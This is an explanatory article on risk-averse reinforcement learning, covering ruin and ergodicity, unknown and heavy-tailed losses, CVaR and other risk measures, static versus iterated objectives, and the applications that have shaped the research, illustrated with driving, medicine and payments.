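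*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. On the direct route, which is 10 steps long, the robot has to cross a crowd, and on one trip in 100 somebody there destroys it. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points a trip, against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

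Baumann and colleagues use the example to warn against averages, but the mistake is to average over a single trip. On the direct route the robot earns at most 8,910 points on average before it is destroyed, however many trips the owner has planned. The safe route earns 80 points a trip for as long as the robot works, and its average total is higher from 23 planned trips onwards. A risk-neutral robot would therefore take the safe route if it counted rewards over its whole working life. If rewards are discounted so that each trip's count less than 92% as much as those of the trip before, the direct route scores higher again.

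In another example, where the average is more misleading, an agent repeatedly stakes all its money on a coin toss that adds 50% or removes 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of the starting sum. In the long run, nearly every agent ends up with almost nothing, while a few win enough to keep the average high. Considering the agent's whole life does not solve this problem. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, also lost money.

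Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, and that permanent harm is infinitely bad, so no benefit can outweigh it. The first claim assumes that the risk does not shrink. If a system started with a 0.1% risk and learned enough from each run to halve it, its total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2%. The second claim would not help rank driving policies, because every policy has some chance of killing someone and would therefore be infinitely bad.

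Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their principle to ruin that spreads through a whole society. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, which would include a single crash, death or empty account. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) offers individuals a more practical rule, which is to ask how much repeatedly taking a risk would shorten their life expectancy. If each exposure carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, ruin comes after 1,000 exposures on average, compared with 10,000 at 0.01%.

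### Nobody observes the probability

All these calculations assume that the probability of catastrophe is known. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that people can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. Policy B has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure, and it would then appear to return 100.1 every time.

An error in the estimated probability of a catastrophe can also change the ranking by CVaR with little effect on the average. If B's catastrophe happened once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, its average would fall only from 100 to 99.1, but its CVaR at 5% would fall from 98.1 to 80, below A's 90.

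Careful analysis does not remove the problem, because the analysis may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

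Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported one. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%, so it matters mainly for rare events.

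The two figures of one in a thousand are guesses, though Ord and colleagues have some evidence that the first is not too high. They cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dose errors in 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. They argue that a flaw in an estimate of one in a billion could hide a much higher risk but not a much lower one, because the estimate is already close to zero. They add that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the doubt. The credal agent's ranges of probabilities serve a similar purpose for estimates that come from records.

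Ignorance is most dangerous when errors are also irreversible. In what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo its choice. Their solution is to let the agent ask a human mentor in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both shrink to zero under certain assumptions, including that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

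### The next loss can dwarf the record

The size of the worst outcome can be as uncertain as its probability. Policy B always loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe, but many real losses have no typical size. Taleb, Read and colleagues contrast body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, whereas one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Wealth has a heavy tail, which means very large values are rare but still far too common to ignore.

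In the best-known model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^k, where m is the smallest loss and k is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the index: 0.65 for the size of detected fraud in firms, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. With an index of 0.65, a loss that breaks the record has a 22% chance of being more than ten times the old record.

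When the index is 1 or less, the model's average loss is infinite, and so is CVaR at every level. The average of the recorded losses does not converge as more losses are recorded. Chen and Wang concede that the money in the world is finite. They defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and because cutting off the tail at a chosen maximum can give results that are misleading or depend on that maximum.

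When losses are heavy-tailed, a sample can miss much of the average loss, even if that average is finite. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, measures how much of the true average comes from losses larger than any in the sample. For 1,000 recorded losses from a Pareto distribution, the expected share is about half with a tail index of 1.1 and less than 1% with an index of 3.

In October 2026, suspected North Korean hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that an attacker had taken about $115 million from Binance in 2022, and that the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The new loss was about 55 times Binance's 2022 loss and four times the Bybit theft. One theft cannot establish the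 shape of a distribution, but it shows that a reserve based on past losses can give very little protection. Fraud on a single card is different because the card's limit caps the loss.

### Low reward or a named catastrophe?

A designer can specify which outcome counts as a catastrophe and penalise its predicted probability, instead of choosing a tail level. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compared this with a penalty on low reward. They trained systems in varied simulated environments where failure did no harm, then moved them to unfamiliar environments, such as one with a car wider than any in training. A group of neural networks predicted the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, and the system took the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

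The reward-based system scored each sequence by the worse half of its predicted returns, which amounts to CVaR at 50%. The state-based system used

score = average predicted return − λ × predicted chance of a catastrophic state.

Zhang and colleagues counted it as catastrophic when the car touched the edge of the road or when the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, hit the floor with its head. They set λ so high that avoiding these states took priority over everything else.

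With its front foot disabled, the half-cheetah scored about 1,400 under the state-based system and 750 under the reward-based one. A system with no caution scored nearly 1,200, so being cautious about reward lowered the score. When the car was twice as wide as any in training, only the state-based system got it round the corner. Specifying which states are catastrophic also covers harm the reward misses, such as when a car cuts across the kerb and earns a high reward for a quick turn. But the state-based system had extra information, since its training data marked the catastrophic states. All the experiments were in simulation.

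More caution did not always make the car safer. Each network classified a state as catastrophic if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at above 50%, and the system used the share of networks that did so as its predicted chance. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 25%, the car often did not make the turn, and it sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training.

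The voting rule could also cause this system to miss policy B's catastrophe. If every network correctly estimated the chance at one in 10,000, none would vote and the penalty would be zero. The votes capture knowledge uncertainty, where some networks predict a crash and others do not, but they miss a small chance that all the networks estimate alike. Basing the penalty directly on the predicted probabilities would fix this, because A and B have the same average and any penalty on B's catastrophe would put A ahead. The designer would still have to think of the catastrophe in advance, and the networks would have to estimate its chance from very few examples.

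The four differences matter to different degrees in driving, medicine and payments. Irreversibility matters most in driving and medicine because mistakes there can kill people, while a bank can often refund a stolen payment. In payments, the greater problem is often that nobody knows how large the next loss could be.

| Difference from variance | Car | Patient | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | An unusually fast trip raises the variance as much as an equally slow one | An unexpectedly good recovery counts as risk | An unusually profitable genuine customer counts as risk |
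| Rarity | About one fatal event per 100 million miles at the human level | A rare drug reaction may not appear in one hospital's records | A very large theft may have no precedent at the firm |
| Irreversibility | Good driving later cannot undo a fatal crash | Death is final, and a dead-end makes it certain earlier | A refund can repair a small loss, but a large one can bankrupt the firm |
| Unknown probability | Test drives may include no fatal crash | Few past patients may resemble this one | Criminals change their methods, and the next loss may exceed any on record |

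## Which applications have driven the research?

Researchers often justify risk aversion by citing car crashes and patient deaths, but they test it mainly on simulated robots, small invented problems and financial markets. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives driving, healthcare and robotics as reasons for safe reinforcement learning, the wider field that covers both constrained objectives and risk measures. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) cites finance, healthcare and autonomous systems, but most of its experiments are on share trading. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) cites "high-stakes applications" and reports tests on standard benchmarks.

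### Experiments from 2017 to 2022

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the research published from January 2017 to August 2022. They searched six digital libraries for "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", or "reinforcement learning" together with a phrase such as "risk sensitive" or "risk management". The search covered English-language articles in computer science, engineering and closely related areas, and found 418 different papers. They kept those from AI-related venues that proposed or extended an RL method for a specific application, tested it in an experiment, and involved risk in the problem or its solution. That left 72 papers with 168 experiments.

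Robot control was the most common kind of experiment, with 62 across 22 papers. Grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a small board, came second with 42 across 26 papers. Together they made up 62% of the experiments.

The same researchers identified 178 risk factors, meaning dangerous or undesirable features of an environment, such as a hole in the floor or a possible loss on a share. Their counts by field are:

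| Field | Risk factors | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problems | 78 | States the agent should avoid (18) |
| Engineering, mostly robots | 63 | States that end the task in failure (16) |
| Computer science, including complex games | 28 | Problems in managing software projects (14) |
| Economics | 7 | Random changes, such as price movements (5) |
| Medicine | 2 | Variation in the reward (2) |

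Of the 178 risk factors, 67 had no real-world severity because they came from abstract examples. Another 22 were potentially fatal, which includes destroying a vehicle as well as killing a person. The main victim was the agent itself in 148 cases and another party, such as a person or another robot, in only 10. Part of this imbalance comes from how researchers model a crash. In two papers with autonomous vehicles in their titles, the agent is the main victim.

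Villalobos-Arias and colleagues were surprised to find so few studies in medicine and economics, but their selection rules partly explain the shortage. The rules would have excluded a study of drug doses in a medical journal and most work in finance journals. The search terms also left out "risk-averse" and "CVaR". The mapping is therefore good evidence of what AI researchers tested under the name of safe RL, but weaker evidence of what doctors or banks were doing.

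The research gives little reason to assume that a method will work outside the field where its designers tested it. Experiments in 58 of the 72 papers covered only one field, and the typical dangers differed between fields.

### Why no risk counted as very rare

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also sorted the risk factors by frequency. They classed 112 as "guaranteed", only 4 as "rare" (a probability from 1% to 10%) and none as "very rare" (below 1%). They could not classify 35 because they lacked information or the environment was too complex.

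Researchers may still have studied some rare disasters, because the definition of frequency is unusual. It is the average probability of the bad outcome over all the state-action pairs that can lead to it. In a grid with a hole, stepping forward from the square before it always means falling in, so the risk counts as guaranteed even if a trained agent never goes near that square.

Averaging can also hide small probabilities. Suppose a car is certain to leave the road from one state and has a 0.1% chance of leaving it from each of nine others. The frequency is (1 + 9 × 0.001) / 10, or about 10%, which falls in the "uncommon" range (10% to 25%).

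The finding suggests that the experiments seldom included a danger that strikes by bad luck after an apparently safe action, but it does not measure how often the trained systems failed. If a run is a single decision, policy B's failure, which happens once in 10,000 runs, would count as very rare, and none of the 143 classified risk factors did. The hazardous cells in Löhr and colleagues' map, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, would fall just inside the "rare" class.

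In the mapping, 90 of the 178 risk factors involved only knowledge uncertainty, so an agent that has learned where the danger lies can always avoid it. If nothing else in the environment is random and the policy makes no random choices, every run from the same start has the same return. CVaR then equals the average return at every level, and a trained risk-neutral system does as well as a risk-averse one. An experiment in such an environment can test whether a system stays safe while it learns, but it can't show that CVaR leads to a better final policy.

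### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 combined "reinforcement learning" with "risk-averse", "risk-sensitive", "CVaR" and "risk-aware" in turn. They returned 23 papers dated January 2025 or later, of which 11 have a clear test area.

Five of the 11 papers are about finance or insurance. Three of them deal with trading. *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Hêche, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) covers contracts for future deliveries of gas, *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) covers Bitcoin, and a paper by Udovichenko and colleagues covers shares. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about hedging, which means offsetting the risk of one investment with another,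 and *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) is about the money an insurer sets aside for claims.

Two more papers use small abstract problems: *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026). The other four cover robot navigation (*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, 2026), analog circuit design (*GLOVA*, 2025), language model tuning (*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, 2025) and autonomous vehicles (*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). None of the 11 papers includes tests on patients or fraud.

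This does not prove that finance has overtaken robotics since 2022, because the sample is small and searching for "CVaR", a term from finance, probably favours financial papers. The remaining 12 papers are about methods or theory and are unclassified. Some may use robot simulators. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), for example, describes its tests in the introduction only as "complex continuous tasks".

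### What finance supplied

Finance supplied variance and CVaR as well as unusually convenient experiments. Udovichenko and colleagues chose financial problems because the idea of risk aversion comes from economics and finance, RL is already common in financial research, and some of the problems have exact solutions.

One of their problems shows why an exact solution is useful. Suppose a share price changes each day by a normally distributed amount with average μ and variance σ². Holding a shares brings an average daily gain of aμ, with a variance of a²σ². For a normal distribution, the usual approximation to the certain equivalent under exponential utility is exact, with λ again the degree of caution:

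aμ − (λ/2)a²σ²

This is largest when a = μ / (λσ²). If the price rises by 1 point a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and λ is 0.01, the best holding is one share. Doubling λ halves the best holding. Researchers can compare this answer with what their system has learned, which they could not do for a busy road or a hospital ward. Ruszczyński and Zhang likewise test their method on an assignment problem with a known solution.

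The reward is also easier to choose in finance, because gains and losses are both measured in money. In autonomous driving, researchers have to guess how many minutes of smooth driving are worth one collision.

Past records are also more useful in finance than in medicine. A small trader barely affects prices, so past prices show roughly what almost any strategy would have earned, whereas a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment they received.

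Hêche and colleagues used records of natural gas futures from 2017 to 2022, with 1,141 variables for each contract and trading day. They tested three methods that learn the whole distribution of returns. The best, C51, did over 32% better than ordinary RL methods. That gain came from learning the distribution, not from caution. When they trained the methods to maximise CVaR, lowering the level α made C51 and one other method more risk-averse, as intended, but the third was less predictable.

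Wu and colleagues trained a CVaR system on daily Bitcoin data and tested it on a later period. It gained 23.6% after trading costs, while buying and keeping Bitcoin gained 35.4%. The system's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, was 9.6%, compared with 47.9% for Bitcoin. Keeping a fifth of the money in Bitcoin and the rest in cash would have had about the same volatility but gained only about 7%, so holding less Bitcoin does not by itself explain the system's results. It is less clear whether CVaR was responsible, because showing that would require comparing the system with a risk-neutral version over more than one period.

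Market records are less useful for large traders, because their orders move prices. Even in finance, some of the evidence therefore comes from simulation alone. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, simulates a market and its order book to include the effect of trades on prices, and acknowledges the lack of tests on real market data as a limitation.

### What robots, cars and patients supplied

Robotics supplied most of the simulators. Two of the most common are Gym, a collection of test environments from OpenAI, and MuJoCo, which simulates the physics of moving bodies. The half-cheetah that Zhang, Cheung and colleagues used is a standard task in such simulators. Researchers can let a simulated robot fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and others can repeat the experiment exactly.

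This convenience makes the tests less realistic. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) describes most standard environments as simplified tasks with few constraints, and offers problems from operations research instead. *HASARD* (2025) argues that safe RL benchmarks too often use simple two-dimensional problems, or robots that receive their own position and movement as direct input. It offers six three-dimensional environments in which the agent receives camera images. These are based on the video game Doom, so even this more demanding test differs greatly from driving on a real street.

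Robotics and driving also encouraged researchers to treat safety as a rule that must hold at every moment. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a robot arm must never exceed its maximum turning force, because doing so once can damage it permanently. Similarly, a car must always keep a minimum distance from other vehicles, because it could keep a good average distance over a trip and still hit the car in front.

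The risk measures in many RL papers still don't match these rules. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that many methods use an abstract risk of low reward. These methods don't specify how a car should combine warning signs, such as odd sensor readings or conflicting messages from other vehicles, or how strongly it should respond.

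Researchers have used patient records and simulated patients from medicine. Medical problems also drew attention to offline learning, because doctors can't try risky doses to see what happens. Kushwaha and colleagues illustrate safety constraints with a policy that must not exceed a maximum dose and must keep the probability of death below a limit.

The shortage of data has also motivated theoretical work. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) mention driving, robotics and personalised treatment as uses for their models. They apply CVaR to knowledge uncertainty, so a policy is rated lower when the data leave more room for bad possibilities. They prove that this pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. A treatment system could therefore start cautiously and become less cautious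 as it gathers data, but it would not be cautious about chance uncertainty.

### Is fraud a test case or only a motive?

Fraud detection has hardly motivated this research. None of the 72 papers in the 2023 mapping has fraud in its title. Hêche and colleagues mention it only in a list of machine learning's uses in finance. A separate search for risk-averse RL in fraud detection returned four papers on fraud and four on risk-averse RL, and none appeared to cover both. One of the risk-averse RL papers, Yu and Shen's *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023), tests its method on two simple decision problems unrelated to fraud.

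RL has also been applied to fraud detection, which it treats as a series of decisions with financial consequences. One example is *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* (2021). In *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent receives four risk scores from older models and sets the probability of blocking the payment. It is judged partly by the value of the fraudulent sales it blocks before authorisation, so larger frauds count for more. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that maximises the average return.

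*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) comes closest to risk aversion. It models a defender who can investigate only a limited number of alerts and an attacker who adapts to the defender's choices. When the defender knew the attacker's capabilities, the trained policy's losses in the fraud test were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives. Two earlier methods based on game theory sometimes did worse than choosing alerts at random, partly because they planned for one period at a time. The trained policy is cautious in that it accounts for a clever opponent. This differs from using a risk measure such as CVaR, which accounts for unlucky draws from a fixed distribution, because a criminal who changes tactics also changes the distribution.

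## What objectives make a system risk-averse?

A designer who wants a cautious system must express that caution as a formula, and different risk-averse formulas can lead to different choices on the same trip. The table applies seven such formulas to the narrow gateway, which returns 10 on 95% of trips and −30 on the other 5%. Parking in the street always returns 7, so it scores 7 in every row. E means the average, P means probability, and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

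| Objective | Formula | Plain meaning | Gateway's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance, β = 0.02 | E[G] − β × variance of G | The average, less a charge for spread | 6.5 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | −(1/λ) × ln E[e^(−λG)] | The sure return that someone with exponential utility would accept instead | 7.6 |
| Value at risk at 10% | Largest x with P(G < x) ≤ α | The return that at least 90% of trips reach | 10 |
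| CVaR at 10% | Largest value of s − E[(s − G)⁺]/α over all s | The average over the worst tenth of trips | −10 |
| Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at 10% | Largest value of −(1/λ) × ln(E[e^(−λG)]/α) over all λ > 0 | A stricter relative of CVaR, built from entropic risk | −25.4 |
| Worst case | Smallest possible G | The worst return that can happen | −30 |
| Failure limit of 1% | Largest E[G] with P(failure) ≤ 1% | The best average among policies that rarely fail | Ruled out |

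With these settings, value at risk and entropic risk send the car through the gateway, and the other five make it park.

The main fault of entropic risk is that it depends on the units of the return. If the engineers start counting in tenths of a point, every return becomes ten times as large. With λ still at 0.01, the gateway now scores −30 and the street 70, so the car parks, although nothing about the trip has changed. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) calls entropic risk often impractical for this reason and because λ is hard to interpret. Entropic risk also fails for the heavy-tailed losses that researchers have found in fraud. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with no upper limit, the average of e^(−λG) is infinite for every λ, so both entropic risk and EVaR give every such policy a score of minus infinity.

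Value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. It is also ambiguous when a quantile falls exactly between two outcomes. For the gateway at 5%, the formula in the table gives 10, while the lower quantile is −30. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that an earlier method for optimising quantiles had confused the two definitions.

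CVaR has the opposite weakness, because at 10% it does not change when the better 90% of trips improve. One remedy is to maximise a weighted mix of the average and CVaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) mentions such a mix in work on charging electric vehicles. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, and its α is no longer simply the share of worst trips.

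A worst-case objective ignores how likely each outcome is. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". A limit on the probability of failure ignores how severe the failure is. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that can exceed the threshold by a little or a lot.

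### What makes a risk measure coherent?

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk and called a measure that meets them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots need the same conditions. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask how a reasonable agency would set the deposit. In terms of returns, the conditions are:

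- Monotonicity: a policy that does at least as well as another whatever happens must score at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding 5 points to every outcome adds 5 to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- Subadditivity (its name when applied to costs): two activities together score at least the sum of their separate scores, because one may go well when the other goes badly.

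The average, the worst case, CVaR and EVaR all meet the four coherence axioms. Coherence therefore does not determine how cautious a system should be, since a coherent objective can ignore risk entirely or consider only the worst outcome.

Mean minus variance fails the first condition because it can rate a sure 100 above the even chance of 100 or 140 from the earlier example. An even chance of b extra points adds b/2 to the average and b²/4 to the variance, so a policy that offers this chance is rated lower whenever b is more than 2/β, even though its outcome is never worse. A smaller β raises this threshold but does not remove it.

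Value at risk fails the fourth condition. Suppose an owner has two cars, each with its own gateway, and uses value at risk at 8%. One car alone scores 10, because it scrapes on only 5% of trips. The chance that at least one of the two cars scrapes is 9.75%, so the pair scores −20, not the 20 that their separate scores add up to. If the cars shared a fault that made them always scrape together, the chance of any damage would fall to 5% and the pair would score 20. Value at risk therefore gives a higher score when both cars fail at once. CVaR at 8% gives the independent cars the higher score, about −21 compared with −30 for the linked ones. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

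Entropic risk fails the last two conditions, because doubling every return makes it as risk-averse as doubling λ would. At λ = 0.01, two cars that always scrape at the same time score about 14.1, less than twice the 7.6 for one car. Positive homogeneity is the most debatable of the four conditions. A change of units should not alter a decision, but doubling the actual losses can more than double the harm if the larger loss bankrupts a firm. An objective that becomes more risk-averse as the stakes rise may then be right, provided the designer fixes the units and chooses λ to suit them.

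### CVaR as an adversary with limited power

A risk measure can also describe an opponent. Hau and colleagues give the standard equivalence for CVaR:

CVaR at level α = the smallest average return under any new probabilities p′ with p′ ≤ p/α for every outcome.

Maximising CVaR is the same as planning against an adversary who may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of a scrape from 5% to 50%, which lowers the average return to 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 10 = −10.

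EVaR gives the adversary a different limit, which applies to the total change:

the sum of p′ × ln(p′/p) over all outcomes ≤ ln(1/α).

At 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of a scrape to about 88.5%, which lowers the average to −25.4. With no limit, the adversary makes the scrape certain, which is the worst case.

Because of this equivalence, CVaR offers some protection against wrong probabilities. If the car's estimate of 5% is too low and the true figure is anything up to 50%, the average return will still be at least −10. But Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this protection doesn't cover events given a probability of zero, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. This is why the CVaR agent of Löhr and colleagues kept crossing hazardous cells that had no crash on record.

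### Once over the whole run, or afresh at each step?

A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole run. An iterated (or nested) objective applies it again at every step, to a quantity that already includes the risk scores of later steps:

ρ(r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + …)))

Here ρ is the risk measure. For the plain average the two are identical, because an average of averages is the overall average. For CVaR they can lead to different decisions. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example, restated here as a car trip. On 90% of trips the road is clear and the return is 2. On the other 10% the car meets a roadblock, where it can wait, which returns 0, or try a side street, which returns 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise.

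| CVaR at 10% | Before the trip | At the roadblock |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to wait | 0 | 0 |
| Plan to use the side street | 0.7 | −2 |

When the car plans its route, the worst tenth of possible trips are exactly those that meet the roadblock. Taking the side street on those trips returns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it is the better plan. If the car recalculates CVaR at 10% once it reaches the roadblock, it averages only the worst tenth of side-street drives, which all return −2. It then waits instead of taking the side street as planned.

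Judged by its original objective, this car does badly, because the CVaR of its trips is 0 when it could have been 0.7. One solution is for the car to commit to its original plan. In this example, that means raising α from 10% to 100% when it reaches the roadblock, because the trips that get there already make up the entire worst 10%. The other solution is to use an iterated objective, which scores the side street at −2 and waiting at 0. A car with this objective plans from the start to wait and never changes its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* cites a proof that iterated risk measures are the only ones that are consistent over time in this way.

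Committing to a plan at the start gives the better result over many trips, but it may be hard to defend to a passenger stuck at the roadblock, who wanted protection from the worst tenth of outcomes and now has a car that treats all outcomes equally. The same could happen to a patient whose treatment has already gone badly, if the hospital set its level of caution for the whole course at the beginning.

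Iterated measures have a different problem because their caution can compound from step to step. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a system using iterated CVaR at 10% accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance of losing 5. This can happen in only three steps. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, and the run returns −5 if all three do and 2 otherwise. The chance of −5 is one in a thousand, and static CVaR at 10% is 1.93. Iterated CVaR is calculated backwards from the last step. If the first two steps have gone wrong, the last has a 10% chance of returning −5, so its score is −5. The second step then has a 10% chance of leading to that score, so it also scores −5, and the same calculation gives −5 for the first. The system would therefore take a sure loss of 4 rather than start the run.

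A static objective allows the adversary one tenfold increase over the whole run, while an iterated one allows a tenfold increase at every step, or a thousandfold over three steps. A designer could compensate by using a milder level at each step. Here a level of 46%, the cube root of 10%, brings the score back to 1.93. But the right correction depends on how many chance events the run contains, and in most problems no single level matches the static score of every policy.

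Iterated CVaR can also give the same distribution of returns different scores, depending on how gradually the outcome is revealed. If a single event with a probability of one in a thousand determined whether the return was −5 or 2, the score would be 1.93, not −5. This makes iterated scores hard to explain to a regulator or a patient, and Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, lists difficulty of interpretation as their main drawback.

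Petrik reports a comparison of policies on five small test problems, where the aim was a high static EVaR. The policies from iterated CVaR scored lower than the risk-neutral policies on all five, for example 217 against 300 on one. The comparison favours static methods because it uses a static measure to score every policy. Even so, a designer who wants good results in the worst runs but chooses an iterated objective for convenience may get worse results in those runs than one who ignored risk.

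Entropic risk avoids the conflict. Without discounting, applying it once to the total return G gives the same result as applying it step by step, because trips on the clear road add the same amount to E[e^(−λG)] under both plans and cannot affect the choice at the roadblock. Entropic risk satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which CVaR violates. With discounting, λ must be multiplied by γ at each step, so the system becomes less cautious during the run.

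### Keeping a running budget

Ordinary RL finds the value of a state from the states that can follow it:

value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (reward + γ × average value of the next state).

This recursion, called the Bellman equation, lets a computer work backwards from the end of a run without considering every possible history. Static CVaR has no such equation in the original states, because the best action can depend on what happens in branches the system never enters. If clear trips returned −5 instead of 2, they alone would make up the worst tenth of outcomes, and the car's action at the roadblock would not affect CVaR.

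Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's 2011 solution starts from the CVaR formula in the table above. For a fixed target s, maximising that formula means minimising E[(s − G)⁺], the average shortfall below the target. This is an ordinary average, so a recursion works if the state also records a budget b, the amount the system still needs to reach its target. After a reward r, the new budget is (b − r)/γ.

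With a target of 1, the car reaches the roadblock still needing 1 point. Waiting would leave it 1 point short. The side street would leave it 3 points short one time in ten, an average shortfall of 0.3, so the car takes the side street. With a target of 0, waiting leaves no shortfall and the side street leaves an average of 0.2, so the car waits. A final search compares the two targets. The target of 0 scores 0, and the target of 1 scores 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7, because the side street's average shortfall over all trips is 0.03. The search therefore picks the target of 1. Because the budget keeps track of the points still needed, the car has no reason to abandon its original plan at the roadblock.

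Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) set out to remove the method's practical drawbacks in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, every step earns zero and the whole reward comes at the end, which gives a learning system little guidance. In a task with no end, the reward never comes. The calculation also reaches the right answer only from a restricted set of starting guesses. From bounded guesses, which are the practical ones, it converges to zero everywhere.

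Muni and colleagues pay the reward as the run proceeds. Each step earns

(b)⁺ − (b − r)⁺,

which is the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. In their illustration γ is 0.5, the starting budget is 0 and the original rewards are 1, −3 and 1. The old scheme pays nothing at any of these steps, while the new one pays 0, −1 and 1. The best policy remains the same, and the calculation now converges to the right answer from any bounded guess. One run of it also serves every level of caution, because α appears only in the final search over targets.

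The budget can take any value in a range, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid and prove an upper bound on the resulting error. For CVaR, the bound is the grid spacing times γ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.95 and α = 1%, that is 1,900 times the spacing, so the guarantee is weak for very cautious systems unless the grid is extremely fine. The actual error may be much smaller, and in their experiment it disappeared as the grid became finer.

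That experiment used a small simulated map on which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell from 100% to 1%, the robot entered fewer craters, and somewhere between 50% and 60% it began choosing a longer, safer route. Muni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only problems small enough to store in a table. Driving and medical treatment involve far too many states for that, so the method still has to be shown to work with neural networks.

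### An earlier shortcut that fails

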